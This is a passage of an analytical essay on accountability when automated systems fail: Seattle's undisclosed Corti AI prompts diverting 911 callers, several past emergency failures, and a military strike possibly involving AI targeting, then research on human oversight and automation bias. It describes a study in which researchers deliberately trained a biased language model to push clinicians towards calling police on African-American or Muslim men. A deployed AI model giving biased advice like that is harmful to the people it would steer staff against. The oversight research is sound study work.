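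Her death is still relevant to the AI because the same relaxed standards apply to everyone dispatchers now divert after a prompt. But her case alone cannot show how often long waits occur. Councilmember Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, pointed out that the city does not track such waits, so it cannot know whether her experience was unusual.

### What happens when a prompt appears

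The department switched on live prompts in December 2023. A medical call now goes as follows.

1. The caller describes the problem to a dispatcher, and Corti's software analyses the conversation. According to Scoggins, it uses the caller's words as well as their pace and tone.
2. If the software classes the call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen.
3. The dispatcher either transfers the caller or ignores the message.
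4. If the dispatcher transfers the call, a nurse in Texas decides what the caller needs.
5. If the nurse orders an ambulance, no city time standard applies to it, and the city does not record the wait.

Lombard said that the department uses AI on live calls only in connection with the nurse line. The prompts therefore push only towards a slower response. Corti's early work in Seattle had the opposite aim of picking out callers who needed help faster. Evidence that software can recognise a cardiac arrest does not show that it can recognise someone who can safely wait. The dangerous error in deciding who can wait is to miss a serious illness that sounds minor, such as the heart attack of the man with the aching jaw.

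### A third more diversions, and no results

In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase in 911 calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected the figure to 32% in late May 2026, after Beekman started asking questions. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

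Even the corrected figure is little help in judging how patients fared. Suppose dispatchers had been diverting 1,000 callers a year and then diverted 1,320. If the extra 320 all had sprains and colds, the prompts freed ambulances for people who needed them. But ten of the 320 might have had early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the increase would still be 32%. The figure also doesn't show how much the nurse line, then less than two years old, would have grown without any prompts.

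The department wanted dispatchers to use the nurse line more consistently. Their rates of use differed, and Sayre hoped the prompts would narrow the gap, but he told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. He still considered the system validated and said the next step was to use it on "higher-acuity calls", meaning more serious ones. The software increased diversions without making them more consistent, so it did not meet the department's goal, and it seems a weak basis for moving on to sicker patients. However, if dispatchers still differ this much, they are probably not all simply following the prompts, which offers the department some support.

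Lombard acknowledged in May 2026 that the department had no measures to share that showed whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. The city was paying Corti about $260,000 a year, but the department could not provide a detailed account of the payments. At the September council meeting, officials said the University of Washington was evaluating the program but did not immediately give details.

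Such an evaluation may be possible with data the city already has. Seattle Innovation & Performance's *March 2026 Updates* (2026) announced software, developed with the fire department and the university's medical school, that links 911 dispatch records with medical outcomes. If those records include callers sent to the nurse line, evaluators could find out how many later went to hospital and in what condition they arrived.

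### Was the system secret?

The Seattle Times started asking about the AI around the end of March 2026. In late May, the department confirmed that it had not told callers about the AI or held a public review. Corti took more than two months to respond to an interview request, and then sent a written statement.

Both organisations had disclosed the partnership to some audiences. Corti advertised it in news releases and in a video featuring the department's lead dispatcher. In 2025 the department demonstrated the technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska, Taiwan and the Coast Guard. The Urbanist had also mentioned Corti in an article on the city's many AI pilots, but described it as a tool for analysing non-emergency calls. A determined resident could have pieced much of this together, but callers, unlike potential customers, had to look for information about the system that analysed their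 calls.

The department's main defence is that dispatchers make the decisions. Lombard said they have "the ultimate authority" over each call and that nobody penalises them for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise says it supports dispatchers without overriding clinical judgement. It also says it does not own Seattle's data and may not use the calls to train models for other customers. The lack of penalties is a real safeguard. Emily Brice, of the non-profit Northwest Health Law Advocates, told Beekman that human control could erode if dispatchers had an incentive to agree with the AI.

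This defence covers only the decision to transfer a particular caller. Dispatchers did not choose to install the prompts, keep them from the public or exempt the nurses' ambulances from time standards. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Telling that person that the dispatcher decided would be true but incomplete if a message on the screen had suggested the transfer.

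Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the same university, was more cautious about the technology itself. She said it was unclear whether the AI was good or bad for callers, and that she had no idea how the department had taken bias into account. After the memo came out in November, experts called for the department to suspend the AI until someone had completed a public evaluation. A suspension would have a drawback if the prompts really do free ambulances for sicker patients, but it seems a modest one while nobody can show a benefit. The nurse line would stay open, and dispatchers could choose callers for it themselves, as they did before December 2023.

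### The review that did not take place

Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city never reviewed Corti's 911 software under the ordinance. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he did not see how the department could avoid such a review.

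The department replied that the software is not surveillance, because it stores no audio and identifies no callers, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). Both points matter for privacy, but they are less persuasive as reasons to skip the review, because software can analyse a person's voice and affect their treatment without keeping a recording or knowing their name. The memo's concern about bias would apply even if Corti deleted everything after each call.

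The city has also applied the ordinance to less novel software. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022), prepared for the City Auditor, examined the fire department's ordinary dispatch system, which recommends which vehicles to send based on the reported problem and the location. It is hard to see why this system needs a surveillance review when software that recommends a nurse instead of a vehicle does not.

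The Seattle Fire Department's July 2026 *Surveillance Impact Report* on aerial technology is a full review, with sections on privacy, costs, racial equity, public comments and civil liberties. A similar report on Corti in 2023 would have raised the memo's main concerns before Corti's first prompt on a live call, and residents could have read about the costs before a newspaper asked about them.

After the Times story, the department handled another Corti product differently. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of an app that transcribes conversations between patients and ambulance crews. Crews tell patients about the app, and patients can refuse it. A crew member corrects the transcript, a language model extracts the medical details, and the crew member checks those details before copying them into the record. Errors in health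 care can be "life impacting", according to the assessment. Lombard had promised that the department would be open about AI from then on, and it published its reasoning for this trial.

Still, it is odd that the note-taking app received this scrutiny and the 911 prompts did not. If the app records a blood pressure reading incorrectly, someone beside the patient can correct it, but a caller whom a dispatcher diverts by mistake may have nobody there. The right to refuse would also be hard to extend to 911 calls, because a person in an emergency can hardly stop to consider a notice about software. A public review beforehand therefore has to provide much of that protection.

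### Who could question whom?

Kettle's committee questioned fire officials on 8 September 2026, with the council acting as the forum and Scoggins answering for his department. Much of the discussion of AI concerned who makes the final decision. Scoggins stressed that the dispatcher does. Councilmember Rob Saka approved, saying "Humans must be in the loop", as KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) reported.

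Kettle made more progress with the nurse line. When he asked about waits, Scoggins replied that AMR was responsible for tracking them, because patients with lower-level emergencies were "now out of our system". Kettle objected that callers may not make that distinction, since AMR is working for the city. He wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, and the city can't change the terms before it ends unless AMR agrees. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked.

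The table sets out what each party could be asked to explain, and how far anyone has got.

| Party | Decision to explain | Who has asked | Records | Consequences so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | Transferring a particular caller | Nobody in public | The city records 911 calls | No penalty for ignoring prompts |
| Fire department | Introducing the prompts without a public review, and relaxing AMR's contract | The Seattle Times, then the council | No outcome measures to publish, and no detailed account of payments | Public criticism and calls to suspend the AI |
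| Corti | How its software selects callers for the nurse line | The Seattle Times | No public measure of its errors | None reported |
| AMR | How long patients wait for ambulances its nurses order | Hogan's estate, in court | Left to AMR, as the city does not track waits | A settlement, but no contractual penalties for such delays |

Diverted callers have the least opportunity to ask questions, even though they have the most reason to. A woman who waits six hours for an ambulance may complain about AMR without suspecting that software prompted her transfer. She would need to find out whether a prompt appeared and what the dispatcher did next. The city would also need a record of her wait, but its contract does not require anyone to provide one.

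The council is better placed because it can question the chief in public, and the department does not need AMR's consent to act on the prompts. Dispatchers are already free to ignore the prompts, so Scoggins could tell them to ignore every one until the university has reported. The council can also now ask about the 2019 memo, which became public two months after the September meeting. In it, a city official advised the department to plan for telling the public. Someone approved live prompts four years later, in 2023, and the council could ask that person whether they had read her advice and, if so, why they did not follow it.

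## Who answered when other automated systems failed in emergencies and war?

Seattle's council could question its fire chief in public, but the city had no record of how long diverted callers waited. In the four failures below, the people asking questions also had unequal powers and saw very different amounts of evidence.

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of software | Who answered, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
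| London, October 1992 | A dispatch system lost track of ambulances, and some patients waited hours | Ordinary | Ambulance managers and a minister, to an inquiry and Parliament |
| Turkey, February 2023 | Google's phone warnings hugely underestimated an earthquake | Detection algorithms that researchers tune after each event | Google, to journalists and readers of a scientific journal |
| Los Angeles County, January 2025 | An evacuation warning for one small area went to nearly 10 million people | Ordinary | The county and its contractor, to members of Congress |
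| Minab, Iran, 2026 | A strike killed about 120 children at a school | A targeting system that uses machine learning, whose part in this strike is unknown | The Pentagon had published no findings by late November 2026 |

### London blamed its ambulance crews

Call-takers in London's ambulance control room used to write each emergency call on a paper form, which a conveyor belt carried to an allocator, who chose an ambulance. The London Ambulance Service wanted software to propose the ambulance in all but the most complex cases, which human allocators would handle. For months, staff used the new system with paper as a backup. On the morning of 26 October 1992, managers removed the paper backup and told staff to rely on the software's proposals alone.

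The software needed accurate information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traces how small errors in this information grew.

1. Radio black spots, overloaded channels, faulty terminals and buttons that crews had not pressed left the system with wrong information about some ambulances.
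2. The software then sent several vehicles to one incident, or passed over the closest one.
3. It also produced exception messages for staff to sort out. Unanswered messages generated more messages, which slowed the software and scrolled off the screens.
4. Patients waited, and callers rang again to ask where their ambulance was. The average time before anyone answered a call peaked at about ten minutes.

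The inquiry team concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system had worked as its designers intended, but that the design was badly flawed. The system crashed on 4 November because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. Nobody had tested whether the backup would take over. The crash did little harm because it happened at about 2 a.m. and staff could return to paper.

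In Parliament on 28 October, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances", including ambulances that had not reported their status and a dramatic increase in calls (Hansard, 1992). She added that crews must press the buttons at the right moment. Managers had long attributed the system's problems to deliberate misuse by crews.

The inquiry team checked both explanations. Ambulances had carried fewer patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October. The extra calls came largely from people reporting the same incident twice or asking about a late ambulance, so they were mostly a result of the failure. The team found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse, but thought the circumstantial evidence pointed to one contributory cause among many.

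The team could reach these conclusions because it was able to take evidence from managers, staff, unions and suppliers, and to examine call statistics, the purchase of the system and the log of known faults. Its three members were the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator of industrial disputes. On 26 October, the log contained 81 unresolved problems. By the service's own definitions, two of them would stop the system from working until they were fixed, and another 44 would worsen the service to patients. Most suppliers had expressed concern about the deadline, but managers had told them it was not negotiable and had given the contract to a small software company with no experience of similar systems.

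The service's board was supposed to oversee such decisions, but the chief executive, John Wilby, set the budget and the original deadline without discussing them with the board. Its members did not know that suppliers had objected. They accepted assurances that managers were fixing the problems and never commissioned a full independent review. The inquiry team wrote that "lines of accountability looked secure on paper". In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum, but it neither received nor asked for the information it needed to question anyone.

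Wilby resigned two days after the system went live. His resignation meant less than it seemed to, because the regional health authority had already decided to move him out of the job, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. The board's chairman, Jim Harris, resigned when the inquiry reported in February 1993. He apologised to Londoners, but pointed out that Wilby had endorsed the system. In a radio interview summarised in Learning on Screen's *Jim Harris on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), he accepted responsibility for the board's failure to deliver, but argued that it had questioned managers properly.

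Bottomley had to return to Parliament, where she admitted that her explanation about excessive calls was "not strictly accurate" and blamed the information she had received (Hansard, 1993). She did not resign. She ordered the health authority to propose stronger lines of accountability within a month, and a year later it published a report, for a public meeting, on its progress with the inquiry's recommendations (Hansard, 1994).

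Nobody established how many people the delays harmed. Union leaders said up to 20 had died. Bottomley called such claims irresponsible because no coroner had blamed a death on a late ambulance. But the inquiry team relied on 26 cases that coroners had considered since November 1991, almost a year before the system went fully live. The Independent reported that two more cases were outstanding. The team left the question to the coroners, who rule on one death at a time, so no one was asked to estimate the total effect on patients.

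### Los Angeles County's two reviews left a gap

On 9 January 2025, with several wildfires burning, Los Angeles County staff prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire. The county's software, from the contractor Genasys, was supposed to send the text and a polygon marking the area to the federal system that alerts phones. The text arrived without the polygon, and the warning went to the whole county. Staff cancelled it within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025).

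A false warning can do harm because people who receive one may ignore the next, and two far more destructive fires were still burning. Over the following days, some phones also kept repeating old alerts, which Garcia's office attributed to separate technical problems such as overloaded networks.

County staff did not know what had happened. The next day, one coordinator texted a colleague, "We didn't send anything out. Promise," according to records that Kofsky (2025) reported for ABC News in *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*. The emergency office emailed a general mailbox at the Federal Communications Commission for help.

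Unlike London's ambulance crews, these operators did not have to wait for an inquiry to clear them. Government Technology's *Tech Not at Fault in Fire Alert Failures, Company Says* reports that Richard Danforth, the head of Genasys, told shareholders that county officials had drawn the area correctly. He did not know whether his company's software was to blame, because Genasys had never managed to reproduce the error. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys had traced the problem to a version of its user interface.

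Garcia's office later called the error a software failure. Genasys replied, "This wasn't a software failure", and blamed a local network disruption. Garcia's office had also mentioned a disruption, but only as what Genasys believed, and it criticised the software for failing to warn the county that the polygon was missing. Even if the network lost the polygon, someone at Genasys had designed how the software would handle an alert without one. It could have held the message and prompted the operator to check it. Genasys says it added new safeguards within 48 hours, including a warning when an alert is about to go to the whole county. Such a quick fix suggests that the company could have added the warning earlier.

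Neither of two reviews then settled what happened to the polygon. Garcia and 13 other members of Congress had sent letters, and his report drew on written replies from the county, Genasys and two federal agencies. Letters are a weak way to investigate a company's code, because the company chooses what to put in its reply. Garcia's report therefore suggested that the McChrystal Group, the consultants reviewing the county's response, might examine Genasys's explanation further.

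KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* revealed that the consultants' 130-page report did not mention the countywide alert. One official said this was because the alert concerned the Kenneth Fire, whereas the review covered only the Eaton and Palisades fires. The county's information centre instead said that Garcia's report had already dealt with the alert. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) also stated that the review was neither an investigation nor a determination of legal liability. A review that assigns no blame may encourage staff to speak frankly, but it cannot replace an investigation when nobody else is conducting one.

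According to Kofsky's records, a county official complained to Genasys on 7 January that when staff selected several zones, the alert went to only one. The next day, a Genasys representative wrote that the company had found an underlying issue that needed more investigation. The countywide alert went out on 9 January. The complaint would have given an investigator a promising place to start, though nobody has shown that the two faults were connected. The public learned of the earlier fault only because journalists requested the records.

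The consequences for Genasys were modest. The county had the state send its alerts from 10 January, then returned to Genasys on 30 January after the company tested its safeguards. In November, lawyers for Eaton Fire victims sued Genasys over 18 deaths, according to Bloomberg Law's *Emergency Alerts Company Sued Over 18 Deaths in LA Fire* (2025), but that case concerns allegedly late warnings, not the false one. Genasys says its software cut the average time to issue an evacuation alert from 40–60 minutes to six, which likely saved hundreds of lives. A county might reasonably keep such a product after one error, but it would still have good reason to find out why the error occurred.

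### Google investigated itself

Google's earthquake alert system uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect the first, faster waves of an earthquake, so it can warn people before the more damaging waves arrive. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that the system must estimate the magnitude within seconds, because waiting for more data leaves people less time to take cover. It sends a "Take Action" alert with a loud alarm if it predicts strong shaking, and a quieter "Be Aware" alert if it predicts light shaking.

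At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-east Turkey while most people were asleep. Google's earthquake alert system estimated the magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The scale is logarithmic, so the actual earthquake released over 20,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.9. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, about ten million people could have received loud alerts with up to 35 seconds' warning, but Google sent 469 of them. Half a million people received the quieter alert, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. That earthquake and another later the same day killed more than 55,000 people.

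At first, Google did not admit that its earthquake alerts had failed in Turkey. According to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*, BBC journalists spoke to hundreds of people in three cities and found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Google's product lead, Micah Berman, responded that the company was confident the system had "fired and sent alerts", IntelliNews reported. The company also told National Geographic that it had sent alerts for both major earthquakes.

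These statements were true but badly misleading. Reporters could look for people who had received a warning, but only Google could count how many loud and quiet alerts it had sent. If it had published those counts in 2023, the dispute would have ended at once.

Google's researchers explained the failure in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, citing limitations in the detection algorithms. In a simulation of the first earthquake, their revised algorithm sent ten million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next very large earthquake because the researchers already knew about this one when they revised the algorithm. The paper's abstract mentions that the system detected the magnitude 7.8 earthquake but not that it misjudged it. Google's announcement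 for general readers described three earthquakes in detail, in all of which the system had alerted millions of people.

One of those was a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system detected it in just over five seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. The system can clearly give useful warnings, but an earthquake of that size does not test the weakness that mattered in 2023.

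Independent research provides some evidence that underestimating the 2023 earthquakes was understandable, but that an error as large as Google's was not inevitable. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated both earthquakes with EPIC, a widely used algorithm that relies on seismic stations. EPIC also tends to underestimate very large earthquakes, because it uses only the first four seconds of data, but it put both at about magnitude 7. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that a rival phone app, Earthquake Network, gave some users up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking.

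Google runs the system itself and describes it as a supplement to official warnings. Nobody reported a penalty or an official inquiry into the 2023 failure. Elizabeth Reddy, of the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was frustrated that the explanation took more than two years. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, worried that some countries might decide they didn't need their own system because Google had one.

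A public agency cannot easily delay explaining a failure. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's warning system, issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the California–Nevada border that never occurred. Within a week, five members of Congress wrote to ask why, according to *False Earthquake Alert* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin.

A company might stop offering warnings if it faced the same demands as a public agency, and many countries have no other warning system. This is a serious objection to making Google pay for every missed warning, but a much weaker one to asking how many alerts it sent, since Google already had the figure and would have lost only some reputation by publishing it.

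### What is known about the strike on Minab

There is much less public evidence about the strike on a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. It also reported that the Minab strike killed about 120 children.

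US officials who spoke to the press attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Each explanation suggests that different people were responsible. If the intelligence was outdated, an inquiry would ask who had to keep it current. If someone ignored a warning, it would ask who received the warning and what they did. "Over-reliance on AI" is the vaguest explanation because it does not specify what the software produced or who relied on it.

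Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir may be right, but too little of the evidence is public for outsiders to confirm or refute this, and the company has an obvious interest in not being blamed. The officials may have interests too, since blaming AI can draw attention away from the people who approved the strike.

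Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. If he did not know, he could not have given the families an account.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the war began. Without them, the evidence does not establish that Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it as a target or misidentified it. Maven's use in the campaign shows only that it could have contributed. The pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or about one every 86 seconds, is suggestive, but it does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

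Suppose an old database still listed a building as a barracks after it had become a school. Software that ranked targets from that database might put the building near the top, and so might a human analyst using the same entry. To find out whether the software made things worse, an investigator would have to know whether it hid the entry's date, left out a conflicting report or encouraged people to skip a check. Officials' remarks to the press do not answer these questions.

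### Did machine learning make it harder to get answers?

London and Los Angeles County both used ordinary software. The inquiry team traced London's November crash to a particular piece of code, but nobody outside Genasys has publicly explained how Los Angeles County's polygon disappeared. This suggests that access to evidence mattered more than the type of software. Google's case is harder to classify because its researchers adjust the algorithms using past earthquakes, but opaque algorithms had little to do with the delay. A count of alerts would have exposed the failure, regardless of how the system had estimated the magnitude.

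All of these systems also depended on information that could be wrong. London's dispatch software had the wrong locations for ambulances, the Genasys alert lost its polygon, and Google's system misread the first seconds of shaking. If the officials' account is right, the planners of the Minab strike used old intelligence. People who take the intentional stance can easily overlook this weakness, which is older than machine learning. London's managers could have prepared for it in 1992 by testing the software with incorrect locations.

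Even when investigators have access, machine learning could make their work harder. If a language model had summarised the intelligence on Minab, investigators could read the summary and the original reports but might not be able to find out why the model left something out. They could run the model again on the same reports to see how often it leaves it out, but they would need the exact version of the model and its instructions, which the military and two companies might each hold in part.

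The greater difference among the four cases was who could insist on an answer. Bottomley's first explanation was wrong, but MPs could question her again, and the inquiry had given them figures to use. In Los Angeles, a contractor held the technical evidence, and the county resumed using its software before anyone had established the cause. Google could decide when to publish because the people it had failed to warn did not elect it or pay for the service. They could switch off the alerts, but they would then have had less warning.

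The military can have better reasons for secrecy than a company protecting its reputation. A full account of how analysts choose targets could help an enemy hide them. But the Pentagon could let investigators with security clearance see the full record and publish a narrower account. That account could state when anyone had last checked the intelligence on the school, whether someone had warned that children were there, and whether Maven had proposed the target, without explaining how the system finds targets.

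## Does leaving the final decision to a human secure accountability?

Speaking about the strike on Minab, Anthropic's chief executive said that a human makes the final decision. Seattle's fire chief said much the same about the prompts on 911 calls. Lawmakers rely on this idea too. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions that computers make alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The EU's AI Act, which covers emergency dispatch, also requires human oversight.

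People who defend an automated system by saying that a human made the final decision imply that this person could have stopped a bad recommendation and can now answer for it. Whether either is true depends on the conditions in which that person works.

### What has to be true of the dispatcher

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that people oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose a mother calls 911 because her son has a fever and a stiff neck. These can be signs of meningitis, which can kill within hours. Software recommends a callback from a nurse, and the dispatcher has about eight seconds to accept this or send an ambulance.

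The dispatcher has causal power if her choice can change what happens to the boy. A button marked "send ambulance" gives her this power only if pressing it sends one. If the centre's rules return every such call to the nurses' queue, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to influence the outcome. An unattractive option is still a real one. For example, she can send the last free ambulance even though this may leave the district uncovered.

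To have enough knowledge, she must recognise the danger and know which action would avert it. She needs to know that a fever with a stiff neck is alarming, that the software may have missed the words "stiff neck", and what will happen to the call if she declines the callback. She does not need to understand the software in detail. Eight seconds may be enough if the screen lists the symptoms the software registered, but probably not if it shows only "nurse callback".

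Self-control means that the dispatcher can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. She can lose it if she is exhausted, or if a shift is so dull that her mind wanders. Having to act fast does not in itself take it away, and Sterz and colleagues count as self-controlled someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a worker. Time pressure is more likely to deprive the dispatcher of knowledge, so that she can still act but no longer knows whether she should.

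A dispatcher also has to want to protect callers. Most surely do, but an employer can give them competing aims, such as by ranking them on how many calls they divert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that interface designers can make good intentions more likely by designing satisfying work, though they may be unable to prevent bad ones.

The first three conditions closely match the usual ones for moral responsibility. A dispatcher who could not have known that the software misses stiff necks is therefore not responsible for the boy's death merely because she pressed "accept". Even if she met all four conditions, she could answer only for her own decision, like Seattle's dispatchers, and not for the eight-second limit.

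An experiment with simulated delivery drones suggests that people notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise a drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. In the earlier rounds, they had also decided faster and more accurately than the other three groups, which performed about as well as one another.

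The AI system thus improved decisions only when it left people no choice, which was also when they felt least responsible. The participants were volunteers guarding imaginary parcels, and the results concern how responsible they felt, not whether they were responsible. Faas and colleagues still warn that a designer who wants users to feel responsible might be tempted to add a second option that makes no real difference. A dispatch centre could do this with a "decline" button that leaves the caller in the same queue.

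### An accurate alert that changed little

In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested whether dispatchers use good advice (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Software analysed emergency calls and estimated, every second, the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When that estimate passed a set threshold, the software could show the dispatcher an alert on screen. From September 2018 to December 2019, a computer randomly assigned each alert to be shown or hidden.

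In 654 of the flagged calls, the patient really had suffered a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert, some 20 seconds longer than the software. Across all the calls it processed, the software caught 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers.

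The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, because more than four in five alerts were false. If they had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. A medical director could reasonably accept or reject this trade-off. But the protocol in Copenhagen let dispatchers ignore alerts, so each of them had to make that judgement alone, within seconds. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain its predictions. A dispatcher could not tell whether an alert was based on a description of gasping or on a wrongly transcribed word.

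The trial could have missed a small benefit. Dispatchers without alerts overlooked only 32 of 336 arrests, which left little to improve, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points. In hindsight, they also thought they should have trained the dispatchers more. Michael Sayre, the Seattle Fire Department's medical director, co-wrote the paper almost three years before Seattle switched on its live prompts. The department therefore had reason to know that accurate software does not by itself improve dispatchers' decisions.

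The Copenhagen system recorded every alert and whether the dispatcher followed it. If a patient died after a dispatcher ignored a correct alert, investigators who looked only at that call would find damning evidence against the dispatcher. They would need the whole log to see that she had probably received four or five false alerts for every correct one.

### When people follow bad advice

Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have trusted the software too little. Automation bias is the opposite problem, a tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Green distinguishes two kinds of error that it can cause. A dispatcher who hears "stiff neck" but still accepts the recommended nurse callback makes an error of commission. If she fails to suspect a cardiac arrest because no alert has appeared, she makes an error of omission.

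Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers simulated the product, so these figures do not show how often real products mislead radiologists.

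Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. An emergency service therefore cannot assume that adding explanations to its software will stop staff from following wrong advice.

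The wording of advice can also change how people respond to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, call the police. The men's race and religion varied at random. Without advice, participants showed no significant bias.

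Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to favour calling the police for African-American or Muslim men. When the advice read "our model thinks you should call for police help", the odds that clinicians would call the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. Non-experts were swayed at least as easily. When the model instead flagged the call "for risk of violence", neither clinicians nor non-experts showed the disparity.

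A dispatch centre could apply this result by replacing "transfer to nurse" with a description such as "fever, breathing normally". Clinicians still responded to flags from an unbiased model, so a flag can still be useful. But the participants read written summaries, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who finished in under five minutes. Dispatchers have to hurry, and a flag may leave them less room for judgement when they have only eight seconds.

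Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested software that advised dispatchers during real ambulance shortages in two Swedish regions. When several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance, the software calculated a risk score for each patient and was randomly assigned to either show the dispatcher who scored highest or hide this. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient, as determined by vital signs that staff measured later, in 68.3% of shortages with the advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The trial covered 1,245 shortages, but the result was only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that rerunning part of their analysis with different random numbers could move it to either side of the significance threshold.

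The advice had a much clearer effect on dispatchers' choices. They chose the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they could see which patient that was, and 54.0% of the time when they could not. The screen also used colour to show whether the software was confident, but dispatchers hardly reacted to this.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often dispatchers followed the advice | 81.7% | 80.3% |
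| How often the advice was right | 78.5% | 67.4% |

People may form a general opinion of a system and apply it to each recommendation, which would explain all of these results. Copenhagen's dispatchers had seen mostly false alerts and overlooked some true ones, while the radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions and believed the wrong ones that followed. This is sensible when there is no time to check each case, but it means that a person's approval is not an independent judgment of that case.

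### Have better systems overtaken these results?

Some of the software in these studies is old. The Copenhagen software dates from 2018 or earlier, and Adam and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small language model by current standards. A new system would probably mishear less and raise fewer false alarms, so dispatchers might heed it more. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models for hospital triage handled missing or unfamiliar data better than older machine learning did, though, as its title suggests, bias remains a concern.

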